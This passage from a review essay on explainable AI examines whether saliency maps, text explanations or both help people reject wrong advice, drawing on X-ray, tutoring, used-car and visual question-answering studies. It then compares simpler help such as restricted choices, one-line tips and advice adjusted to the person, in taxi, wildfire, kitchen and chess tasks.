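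ADESSE's lists show the inputs behind a forecast, such as requests in the past ten minutes, but not the reward expected from a move. The success of reward bars therefore supports adding a line such as "north should bring 14 points from drop-offs and lose 3 to empty driving" more than it supports the lists as they are.

In the Ms. Pacman experiment with saliency maps, people had to follow the game and interpret changing colours at the same time. Video itself was probably not the main problem, because the video of two outcomes worked well with reward bars. In that video, the movement was the explanation. A taxi map that stays still for ten minutes avoids the difficulty of following movement and interpreting colours at once.

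Time pressure also differed greatly. Anderson and colleagues gave people eight minutes for most decisions, while players in Overcooked-AI had seconds. The esports study by Robertson and colleagues falls in between. Its short texts improved recall, while the longer ones took more effort to read. Players in the taxi game spent about 40 to 50 seconds on each move, which is enough time to read a sentence and glance at a saliency map, but not to look at 120 of them.

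Finally, it is easier to improve someone's understanding of an agent than their results. An explanation can help with every question in a test of understanding, but in a task with advice it can improve the result only if it changes what the person does. If a taxi driver already follows good advice 90% of the time and an explanation raises this to 95%, it changes fewer than one move on average over a 12-step round in which all the advice is good. An explanation could make more difference when the advice is bad, but none of these experiments reports how often people rejected bad advice.

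## Do combined explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Even a good adviser sometimes recommends a poor move, and an explanation should help people notice when it does. Researchers seldom test whether explanations do this. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI predictions about medical images. Of these studies, 33 explicitly measured whether clinicians understood the explanations, and the same number explicitly measured trust. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations affected how readily clinicians accepted wrong predictions.

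About three quarters of the studies of understanding and trust reported an improvement. Results were much less favourable in the six tests with wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI's advice in 86% of the cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong.

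High ratings are therefore weak evidence that an explanation is safe to use. If a display makes people trust every recommendation more, they will also trust the wrong ones more.

### Measuring reliance on right and wrong advice

Average performance can be misleading too. Suppose a person has two options at each decision, so that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right choice. The share of right decisions is then

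$$A = p\,f_r + (1-p)(1-f_w)$$

where *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, *f* with the subscript *r* is the share of right advice the person follows, and *f* with the subscript *w* is the share of wrong advice the person follows.

If the adviser is right 70% of the time and a person follows 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, 71% of the person's decisions are right. Suppose a new explanation raises both rates of following advice by 10 percentage points. The person's accuracy rises to 75%, although they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. A different explanation could produce the same 75% by reducing the share of wrong advice followed from 50% to 37%. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

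Even then, following wrong advice doesn't always mean that the advice caused the mistake. A driver who had already decided to go north will go north when the adviser wrongly recommends it. Researchers can separate the two by asking people to decide before they see the advice and again afterwards. According to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies in their review did so. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines the four outcomes that matter when either the first decision or the advice is right, but not both:

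| First decision | Advice | Person keeps the first decision | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |

Two ratios summarise the table. They appear with slightly different labels in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023):

$$\text{Relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{correct AI reliance} + \text{incorrect self-reliance}}$$

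$$\text{Relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance} + \text{over-reliance}}$$

Suppose that on 20 steps a driver's first choice is wrong and the advice is right, and the driver switches to the advice on 15 of them. Relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 0.75. On ten other steps the first choice is right and the advice is wrong, and the driver keeps the first choice on four. Relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.4. This driver usually accepts right advice but too often gives up a right choice to follow wrong advice. An explanation that helps people tell right advice from wrong should raise at least one ratio without lowering the other.

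The ratios leave out every step on which the first choice and the advice are both right or both wrong. This matters in the taxi task because there are at least 17 possible moves, so a driver and an adviser can easily pick different bad ones. Asking for two decisions at each step also takes time, and committing to a choice may change how people respond to advice. In the experiments with maps and text described below, people saw the advice before making their only decision, so the researchers could compare how people responded to right and wrong advice but could not calculate these ratios.

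### Chest X-rays with a map, a text or both

The most direct test of a combined explanation against wrong advice is a medical study, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant looked at 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI adviser suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers chose the cases so that the adviser was right 70% of the time.

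Each participant saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions, in random order: the advice alone, the advice with a saliency map, the advice with a short text, and the advice with both. About six of the 20 recommendations in each condition were wrong. The same classifier made all the predictions, but the researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI model so that their opinion of one display would not affect their opinion of the next.

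The map came from Grad-CAM, a gradient method that colours the areas with the most influence on the predicted finding. A network trained on sentences from radiologists' reports wrote the text, describing the evidence based on the predicted finding and the image features. This network didn't use the map, so the text and the map could point to different evidence. The text also may not have accurately reflected how the classifier reached its prediction.

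When the advice was wrong, people who saw only the text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw both the text and the saliency map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only the map. Over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. People agreed with the adviser in 67.3% of all cases when they saw only the text, and in 63.8% on average in the other conditions.

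Adding a map to a text explanation seems to undo some of the harm the text does. But Kayser and colleagues do not report that the combination was better than unexplained advice across all the wrong recommendations. The result gives designers who have already decided to show text a reason to add a map, but it doesn't give them a reason to expect that people will catch more errors with both than with no explanation.

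### Good explanations of wrong advice

Kayser and colleagues also studied how the quality of an explanation changed its effect. Three expert radiologists rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained, on a scale from 1 to 7. This differs from faithfulness, because an explanation can describe the X-ray correctly without reflecting how the model worked. Wrong advice can come with a highly rated explanation, for example if the AI wrongly suggests pneumonia but the text correctly describes a shadow that would be relevant to that diagnosis.

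Splitting the explanations into a higher-rated and a lower-rated half gives four situations. The paper illustrates each with one X-ray:

| Advice | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Lower-rated | The adviser suggested a partly collapsed lung, and the poor explanations helped people notice the error |
| Wrong | Higher-rated | The adviser suggested bleeding in the lung, and the explanations misled people into agreeing |
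| Right | Lower-rated | The adviser correctly suggested inhaled material in the lung, but people did worse than with no explanation |
| Right | Higher-rated | The adviser correctly suggested pneumonia, and people did well, especially with text |

Explanations helped when good ones accompanied right advice and poor ones accompanied wrong advice. In these cases, combining saliency maps with text led to higher accuracy than no explanation (by 6.3 points), text alone (7.1 points) or maps alone (4.5 points).

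When the quality of the explanation did not match the quality of the advice, explanations tended to do harm. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points with maps and by 3.9 points with the combination, although the latter drop was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Text was especially persuasive. When a highly rated text accompanied wrong advice, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the adviser than they were without an explanation. This persuasiveness helped when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. In those cases, people with text were 5.7 points more accurate than those with the combination.

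These gains and losses explain why the overall averages were so similar. They also mean that a designer can't get the 6.3-point gain just by adding both explanations, since nobody knows in advance which cases will match. Making every explanation more convincing would help with right advice but make wrong advice harder to reject. It would be better for an explanation to look weak when the reasons behind the advice are weak. A faithful explanation is more likely to do this, because it doesn't replace a weak reason with one that only sounds sensible.

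The radiologists rated the maps, the texts and the pairs separately, which weakens the comparison between displays in the matching cases. An X-ray could have a highly rated map and a poorly rated text, so the matching cases may not have been the same X-rays for each display. The statistical model allows for some X-rays being harder than others, which reduces this problem.

### Which effects survive correction?

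Kayser and colleagues compared many pairs of conditions, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that some will appear significant by chance. They therefore also report results with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *k* with

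$$\frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

Results are ordered from the smallest p-value to the largest, and all those up to the last one below its limit count as significant. With ten comparisons, the limit is 0.005 for the smallest p-value and 0.01 for the next. A result with a p-value of 0.045 counts as significant only if at least nine of the ten comparisons are significant.

After this correction, some effects were no longer significant, but the combination still gave a significant boost in the matching cases. That fits the original p-values, which were below 0.005 for the combination's advantage over no explanation and over text alone. The results for wrong advice bear most directly on over-reliance, but they are more tentative because their p-values were reported only as below 0.05.

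### The display people liked

Participants ranked the four versions of the adviser after the experiment. The table also shows how long they took per X-ray and their accuracy in the matching cases. Kayser and colleagues report 76.5% accuracy for text, and the other three accuracies follow from the differences they report.

| Display | Average rank (1 is best) | Seconds per X-ray | Accuracy in matching cases |
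|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.98 | 36.0 | 77.3% |
| Saliency map | 3.11 | 39.6 | 79.1% |
| Text | 1.85 | 42.8 | 76.5% |
| Both | 2.05 | 43.1 | 83.6% |

The doctors ranked text best on average, although they were least accurate with it when the advice was wrong. They also rated it highest on all five qualities they were asked about, and thought the adviser with maps was 17% less accurate than the adviser with text, when both were equally accurate. A designer who relied on these doctors' preferences would probably have picked the display that made them most likely to accept mistakes.

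The combination was almost as popular as text alone, and slightly more people ranked it first (40.0%, compared with 38.9% for text). Reading the text added about seven seconds, and including the map added only another 0.3 seconds, which was not significant. People may have taken in the map at a glance, or some may have ignored it when they had text to read.

The X-ray decisions did not affect one another, whereas a driver who follows bad advice has to make the next decision from a worse position. Kayser and colleagues also tried to prevent opinions about the adviser from carrying over between conditions. In a long series of decisions, though, the opinion a person has formed after 30 steps may matter as much as the explanation at step 31. Nobody appears to have tested whether the results transfer to sequential tasks.

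### Highlighting that did not offset the text

A later experiment did not find the same benefit from adding a visual explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. The adviser, GPT-4, was right 80% of the time. Everyone judged 20 responses in each of five conditions: no advice, advice alone, advice with a text explanation, advice with the important words of the praise highlighted, and advice with both.

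The table averages the results of the two groups.

| Condition | Mistakes when the advice was wrong | Mistakes when the advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 53% | 24% |
| Advice alone | 71% | 17% |
| Highlighting | 72% | 15% |
| Text | 77% | 14% |
| Text and highlighting | 78% | 12% |

The people in the first row received no advice, yet they made mistakes in 53% of their responses to cases that the adviser got wrong. Much of the apparent over-reliance in the other rows is therefore due to the difficulty of these cases, which is why researchers need a group without advice.

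Text significantly increased mistakes when the advice was wrong and reduced them when it was right, as would happen if people simply agreed with the advice more often. Highlighting had no significant effect on either, and there was no sign that it made the accompanying text less persuasive. If highlighting had worked as the maps seemed to work for the X-rays, mistakes in the last row should have fallen well below 77%.

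The experiment is not a direct replication. The highlighting marked words in a short passage that participants could read for themselves, so it probably added less than a heatmap on an X-ray. GPT-4 produced both the text and the highlighting from the same prompt, and the two would often have pointed to the same phrases. Each condition included only four wrong recommendations per person, which makes a moderate effect hard to detect.

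The result for text alone is consistent with a dermatology experiment described in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). Lay people and physicians diagnosed pictures of skin lesions with an AI adviser. When the advice was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% if the AI gave only its answer and by 21.1% if it added a text written by a language model. Physicians were much harder to mislead. Seeing the text did not make them significantly more accurate, but their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. An experienced taxi driver might similarly recognise a bad reason that a new driver would accept.

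### Predicting when a system will fail

To reject wrong advice selectively, people need some idea of when the adviser is likely to fail. Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, using a system that answered questions about photographs, such as what a man in the picture was doing. The 90 participants saw the photograph and the question, predicted whether the system would answer correctly, and then learned its answer.

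The researchers divided participants into six groups of 15. One group saw no explanations. Three saw versions of a heatmap of the system's attention, and one of these could also redraw the map to see how the answer changed. Another group saw boxes around the most relevant objects, a diagram of how the objects were related, and a short text. The last group saw all the explanations. A program wrote the text by finding the objects that overlapped most with the heatmap's highlighted areas and using descriptions people had written of them, so the text partly put the heatmap into words.

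Explanations improved people's predictions, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the system was wrong (p < 0.0001, compared with p = 0.061 when it was right). This suggests that maps and text can reveal mistakes. If a question is about a man's hat and the heatmap highlights his shoes, a viewer has good reason to expect a wrong answer. However, the results are probably less certain than the p-values suggest, because the 90 people gave more than 10,000 answers and the reported test does not seem to account for repeated answers from the same person.

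The group that saw everything did no better than the other groups with explanations. In interviews, some people said there was too much information, and some were confused when explanations conflicted. People who saw everything completed only about 56 trials each in the one-hour session, compared with 122 for people who saw a single heatmap, although rating every explanation took up part of that time. No group saw exactly one map and one text, so the experiment can't show whether a simpler pair would have worked better.

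Ratings were again a poor guide in the cases that matter most, when the system was wrong. People who rated an explanation as more helpful made worse predictions in those cases, although they made better ones when the system was right. An explanation may seem helpful simply because it makes the system look competent.

The participants also did not have to resist a recommendation, since they made their predictions before seeing the system's answer. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" next to a heatmap may look for signs of pneumonia in the coloured area. Someone who hasn't seen the system's answer has less reason to look for confirmation.

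### When two assessments agree

A map and a text that support the same advice can look like two separate pieces of evidence. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond when an adviser shows them two assessments that agree. They asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. The adviser, GPT-5.1, made three assessments of each car, one from the photographs, one from specifications such as mileage and age, and one from everything together.

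Everyone saw the overall assessment. Half also saw the two separate ones, and half of each group saw written explanations. The researchers chose the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time both when the separate assessments agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement was therefore not a sign that the advice was right in this experiment.

| Separate assessments | Display | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
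|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed | Shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | Hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed | Shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Seeing that the assessments agreed made people follow right advice more often and reject wrong advice less often. With the earlier formula, accuracy on these listings rises from 62.5% (0.75 × 0.708 + 0.25 × 0.375) to 66.3%. Someone looking only at average accuracy would conclude that the display had helped, even though people caught a third fewer of the adviser's mistakes. Seeing that the assessments disagreed had almost no effect.

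Written explanations had a similar effect. People with explanations followed 74.6% of the right advice, compared with 69.9% without them, and rejected slightly less of the wrong advice (37.7% versus 40.0%, not a significant difference). Average accuracy ranged from 61.8% with only the overall advice to 66.9% with both the separate assessments and explanations. No group reached the 75% accuracy they would have achieved by always following the adviser, because they rejected right advice more than twice as many times as wrong advice.

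The experiment varied the sources of the advice, not how it was explained. The separate assessments were verdicts based on different information, and nobody saw a heatmap, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about whether a heatmap helps people judge a text explanation. It does suggest that people may treat agreement on the screen as confirmation without asking whether the sources are independent.

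The more independent two assessments are, the more their agreement should count. Suppose each is right 75% of the time and there are only two possible answers. If their errors are independent, both are right in 56.25% of cases and both are wrong in 6.25%, so they are right 90% of the time when they agree. If one is a copy of the other, they always agree and are still right only 75% of the time.

A map and a text based on the same attributions are close to copies of each other, so their agreement is no evidence that the advice is good. ADESSE's list and heatmap explain different parts of the adviser, but both depend on the same forecast. If the network wrongly predicts 20 requests in a cell because a concert has just ended there, the heatmap shows high demand per taxi and the list gives reasons for that demand. To the driver, the two displays seem to support the advice independently, although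 both contain the same mistake.

### Does the map check the text or make it more convincing?

The X-ray experiment is the best evidence that people can use a map to check a text. If a text describes a problem in the lower left lung and the map highlights the right shoulder, a doctor has a reason to doubt the advice. Kayser and colleagues found that when people correctly rejected advice, they rated less medically correct maps as more useful, which suggests that odd-looking maps helped reveal errors.

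But this last pattern did not appear with the combination, so it isn't clear that people used the map this way when they also had a text. A simpler possibility is that the map distracted people from the text or made the adviser look less competent, so they agreed with the advice less often, whether it was right or wrong. That would explain the better results on wrong advice, and also why people with the combination did worse than those with text alone when right advice came with a poor explanation. It does not easily explain why the combination did better than unexplained advice in the matching cases, which is the result that remained significant after correction.

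The used-car and tutoring experiments fit the view that more supporting material mainly persuades people. But neither included a heatmap of an image, and the visual signals in the tutoring experiment may have been too weak to expose a bad reason. Evidence about conflicting explanations is mixed. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work by Morrison and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to question an AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted, but that misleading visual and written explanations could reinforce each other. In the used-car experiment, people noticed the conflict but didn't act on it, perhaps because nobody had told them what it meant.

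Both accounts can be right in different cases. A map can help people check a text if it could contradict the text and people know how to recognise a contradiction. When both look sensible, they may persuade people more together than either would alone, whether or not the advice is right. On the present evidence, adding a map is a reasonable precaution against the text's persuasiveness, but it does not reliably make people notice errors.

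For a taxi adviser, this favours mapping data that the forecast did not produce. If the list shows recent requests as the reason for a high forecast, a map of actual requests over the past half hour would show whether they came from a whole district or from one theatre door. ADESSE's heatmap can't show this because it uses predicted requests. The display could also describe a conflict in words, for example "the forecast is high, but only this cell has been busy". Mishra and colleagues similarly suggest explaining why two assessments disagree instead of giving separate reasons for each.

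Testing whether a combined display helps people reject wrong advice in a sequential task would require planned mistakes, which the taxi game's designers do not report including. Researchers could make the adviser recommend a poor move at a few chosen steps and compare how often players follow it with a saliency map, a text, both or neither. The poor moves should vary in how many points they lose, since accepting one that loses only half a point is hardly a mistake.

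Sequential decisions also make it harder to compare the displays. A player who rejects a bad recommendation on the third step is in a different cell on the fourth, and soon receives different advice from a player who accepted it. It would then be hard to separate the effects of the displays from the effects of the players' situations. Researchers could avoid this by moving all players to the same cell, with the same requests and taxis, before each planned mistake. They could also let some games run without interruption to find out whether players who have followed one bad recommendation become more careful about the next.

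## When does simpler help work as well as an explanation?

A combined explanation takes time to read, so it is worth showing only if people decide better with it than with something simpler. Researchers have tested simpler help in sequential tasks, such as removing poor options or giving a one-line tip. No study appears to have compared any of these directly with a saliency map with text, so the evidence comes from separate experiments.

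### Removing the worst options

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, built a wildfire game that differs from ADESSE's. The forest is a 10-by-10 grid. At each step the player picks one burning tile to put out, and the fire then spreads at random to neighbouring healthy tiles. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire dies out. The system fades some burning tiles, which the player cannot select. It doesn't recommend any of the remaining tiles or give reasons.

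To choose which tiles to fade, a program takes an agent's Q-values and rescales them at each step, so that the best action scores 1 and the worst 0. It keeps an action *a* if

$$\tilde q(s,a) + W \ge \tilde q(s,a_{\text{best}}) - \varepsilon$$

where *q* with a tilde is the rescaled value, ε is how far below the best an action may fall, and *W* is a small random boost. Suppose four moves have Q-values of 12, 11.5, 8 and 2, which become 1, 0.95, 0.6 and 0. Ignoring the boost, an ε of 0.1 keeps the first two moves and an ε of 0.5 keeps three. With an ε of 1 the person can do anything, and with an ε of 0 the agent in effect plays alone.

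The boost makes ε easier to tune because it makes the average reward change gradually with ε, so a result at one value gives some information about nearby values. Without the boost, a tiny change in ε could suddenly add an action to the set. The tuning program splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and has people play games at the midpoint of each half. It drops any interval that does clearly worse than the best one, halves the rest and tests the new intervals with more games. In the experiment, people played at many values of ε, and the researchers ran this search on the recorded results.

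The 1,600 participants played ten games each. At the best setting, with ε at about 0.1, people choosing from the agent's shortlist earned an average total reward 29.65% higher than people who could choose any burning tile, and 2.31% higher than the agent alone. The total reward is roughly minus the number of tiles lost, so the shortlist cut tile losses by about 30%. Most of this gain came from the agent, which was much better at the game than unaided players. If the agent alone lost 40 tiles, people choosing from its shortlist would lose about 39. Straitouri and colleagues picked the best setting from the same games they report, which tends to make a small advantage look larger.

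The drawback is that the person cannot choose an excluded action, even with a good reason. A taxi driver who knows that a concert is about to end could not drive there if the adviser had ruled out that cell. The game hardly tests this problem, because the agent received the state of the forest and the players had no information that it lacked.

The rescaling shares a weakness with the shading of ADESSE's arrows, since both depend on the worst action. If a fifth move in the example had a Q-value of −108, the other four would all score above 0.9. An ε of 0.1 would then keep all four, including one that is ten points worse than the best. Straitouri and colleagues used the same ε at every step and suggest that varying it could improve results.

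### One-line tips

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) used the virtual kitchen mentioned at the start to test help that people could ignore. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, players assigned chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, and tried to finish four burgers in as few steps as possible. In a harder version, the chef left after two rounds and the players had to play four more rounds without one.

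The researchers first recorded people playing without tips, and estimated Q-values for a trained policy. A program then scored each possible tip ρ by

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T} Q^*\bigl(s_{i,t},\,(a_{i,t}\oplus\rho)(s_{i,t})\bigr)$$

where *k* is the number of recorded games and *T* the number of steps. The symbol ⊕ means that the tip replaces the player's action wherever it applies and leaves the other actions alone. The best tip is therefore the one that would have raised the Q-values of people's actual decisions the most. A tip about a common but harmless mistake gets a low score.

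For the kitchen without a chef, the program chose "Server should cook twice", although the server needs 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef only 8. Sharing the cooking makes sense because a sous-chef who cooked all four burgers would spend 32 steps on cooking alone, and the best possible game takes 34 steps in total.

The main experiment included 1,317 people in the full kitchen and 1,011 in the harder version. Within each version, people were randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group saw the program's tip, one saw the tip that earlier players had voted for, one saw a tip based on how often the trained policy took each action, and one saw no tip.

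| | Full kitchen | Kitchen without a chef |
|---|---|---|
| Program's tip | Chef should never plate | Server should cook twice |
| Best possible number of steps | 20 | 34 |
| Average in the last round with the program's tip | 22.5 | 37.1 |
| Played perfectly with the program's tip | 35% | 19% |
| Played perfectly in the other groups | 24–29% | under 1% |

In both kitchens, people with the program's tip finished significantly faster than every other group. Without a chef, people who saw no tip needed four rounds to reach the level that people with the program's tip reached in round one.

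People were slow to accept the program's counterintuitive tip. More of them followed the earlier players' suggestion, "Server should cook once", which sounds more sensible but rules out a perfect game. The share who followed the program's tip more than doubled over the four rounds. One player ignored it at first because the server was slow, but after having trouble "tried it and came out ahead". Others never worked out how to use it.

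A reason might have sped this up, but a follow-up experiment suggests that getting people to follow the tip is not enough. *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning*, the published version of the study, reports that paying people to follow the tip in the first two rounds without a chef raised compliance in the last round by 18% but saved only 0.4 steps. Combining payment with a message that successful players had followed the tip raised compliance by 13% and saved almost no steps. The players also had to rearrange the rest of the work around the tip. An explanation would therefore have to show what the tip makes possible, for example that the sous-chef will be free to plate later. None of the groups saw such an explanation.

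A correct tip could also fail to help. "Sous-chef should plate twice" is part of perfect play without a chef, but people who saw this tip did worse than those who saw none. The tip concerns the end of the game, when little can change, and doesn't address the cooking, which delays everything else.

### Advice for someone who follows only part of it

The program scored each tip as if the player would make perfect decisions afterwards. The taxi adviser's Q-values rest on a similar assumption, which is why the detour in the earlier example could earn less than the driver's own habit. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose changing the advice to suit the person. They describe what the person will actually do as a mixture:

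$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

Here π_alg is the recommended policy, π_base is the person's habit, and θ is the share of recommendations the person follows. The adviser looks for the recommendations that give the mixture of the two policies the highest reward.

Suppose a taxi driver can stay put and earn 10 points, or drive to an unfamiliar or a familiar district. In the unfamiliar district, the driver's total is 20 if they follow the adviser's next move and 4 if they choose their own. In the familiar district, the totals are 15 and 13. The table shows the expected total once the driver has reached each district.

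| Share of advice followed | Unfamiliar district | Familiar district |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 15 |
| 80% | 16.8 | 14.6 |
| 50% | 12 | 14 |
| 30% | 8.8 | 13.6 |

The adviser should recommend the unfamiliar district only to drivers who follow more than about 64% of its advice. For a driver who follows 30%, that district is worse than staying put. If the driver refuses the first recommendation, it makes no difference which district the adviser named.

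Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that an adviser can compute the best recommendations about as easily as an ordinary policy. They also show that these recommendations never do worse on average than the person's habit, because the adviser could always recommend the habit itself. Both results require good estimates of the habit and θ. In the basic model, θ is the same in every situation, but an extension lets it vary.

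People often override advice for good reasons. In a field experiment that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe, merchants overrode a system's recommendations 71% of the time, and profitability fell by 5.77%. But their overrides raised profitability for products in a growth stage, probably because the merchants knew things that weren't in the sales history. An adviser that treated these overrides as mere habit could weaken its advice in the wrong places.

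In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in chess. They trained a network on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of a given strength would continue. Their program picked the move with the best expected result for such a player, while the chess engine Stockfish picked the best move for a player who makes no mistakes afterwards.

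Twenty people played 600 chess games from positions in which one move had just been made for them. This was Stockfish's move, a move chosen for players like them, or a typical human move. Players rated under 2000 won significantly more often after the move chosen for players like them (p < 0.001). Among the weakest players, the gap in win rate between that move and Stockfish's was over 35%. Stronger players did about equally well after either of those two moves.

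These gaps are much larger than an adviser could expect in ordinary play, because the researchers chose positions where they predicted an advantage of at least 20%. In simulations from random positions, the advantage over Stockfish's move was only 0.3% to 2.5%. The participants also could not refuse the move, so the experiment shows which moves suit people without testing whether they would accept them as advice.

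The benefit of adjusting advice to the person also depends on how often the adviser steps in. In simulated games, the moves chosen for weak players (rated 800) worked better than Stockfish's when the program replaced up to half of the player's moves. For strong players (rated 2400), they worked better only when it replaced up to 5%. With more frequent help, the player's own mistakes affect less of the game, and the engine's best move becomes the better choice. A taxi adviser makes a recommendation at every step, so adjusting its advice is worthwhile mainly for drivers who often ignore it.

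An explanation could make some of this adjustment unnecessary. In the taxi example, the adviser should recommend the familiar district to a driver who follows half of its advice, for an expected 14 points. If an explanation raised that share to 80%, the adviser could recommend the unfamiliar district instead, for an expected 16.8. The explanation would add 2.8 points, not counting the time it takes to read. If the adviser adjusts its advice, ADESSE's arrows would also have to change. They show the moves of a policy based on full obedience, so the arrow in the driver's cell could point away from the recommended district.

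### Which kind of help fits which task?

| Help | To read at each step | Can the person choose another action? | Gives reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted choice | which options remain | only among those that remain | no |
| Written tip | nothing new once learned | yes | no |
| Adjusted advice | one recommendation | yes | no |
| Map and text | a map and a short text | yes | yes |

When a person has only a few seconds per step, restricting their choices or teaching them a tip beforehand is safer. A taxi driver with ten minutes has time for an explanation. The taxi game had no round that gave the advice alone, so we don't know how much time the explanation adds.

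Restricting a person's choices suits tasks where a few actions would be disastrous and the system reliably recognises them. An insulin adviser could block obvious overdoses and let the patient choose among the remaining doses. The restriction is dangerous if the system might exclude the only good action. Straitouri and colleagues write that high-stakes uses would need further work on safety and fairness. A designer could let the person unlock the faded options after a warning, but the restriction would then become advice, and the experiment's results might no longer hold.

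The case for an explanation is strongest when the person knows something the system doesn't, like the driver who knows that a concert caused the last busy half hour. The other kinds of help don't indicate what the system has overlooked. But this argument is based on what the display shows, and the experiments with wrong advice give only limited reason to expect that people will use the explanation well.

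There is good evidence that tips help people who must eventually manage alone. Players who saw the tip "Server should cook twice" also discovered other parts of perfect play that it didn't mention, such as having the server chop only once. In chess, written reasons improved players' later unaided games, but a highlighted move alone did not. The wildfire experiment did not test whether people played better after the restrictions were lifted, and someone who never sees the bad options may not learn why they are bad.

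Someone who has to justify a decision to a patient or a supervisor needs faithful reasons, and saying that the system left two options justifies little. A designer could still combine the two approaches by first removing the clearly poor moves, then explaining only how the remaining ones differ. If two moves remain, a short text could compare their expected rewards and a map could mark where each one leads. This would be far less to read than an explanation of all 17 or more moves.
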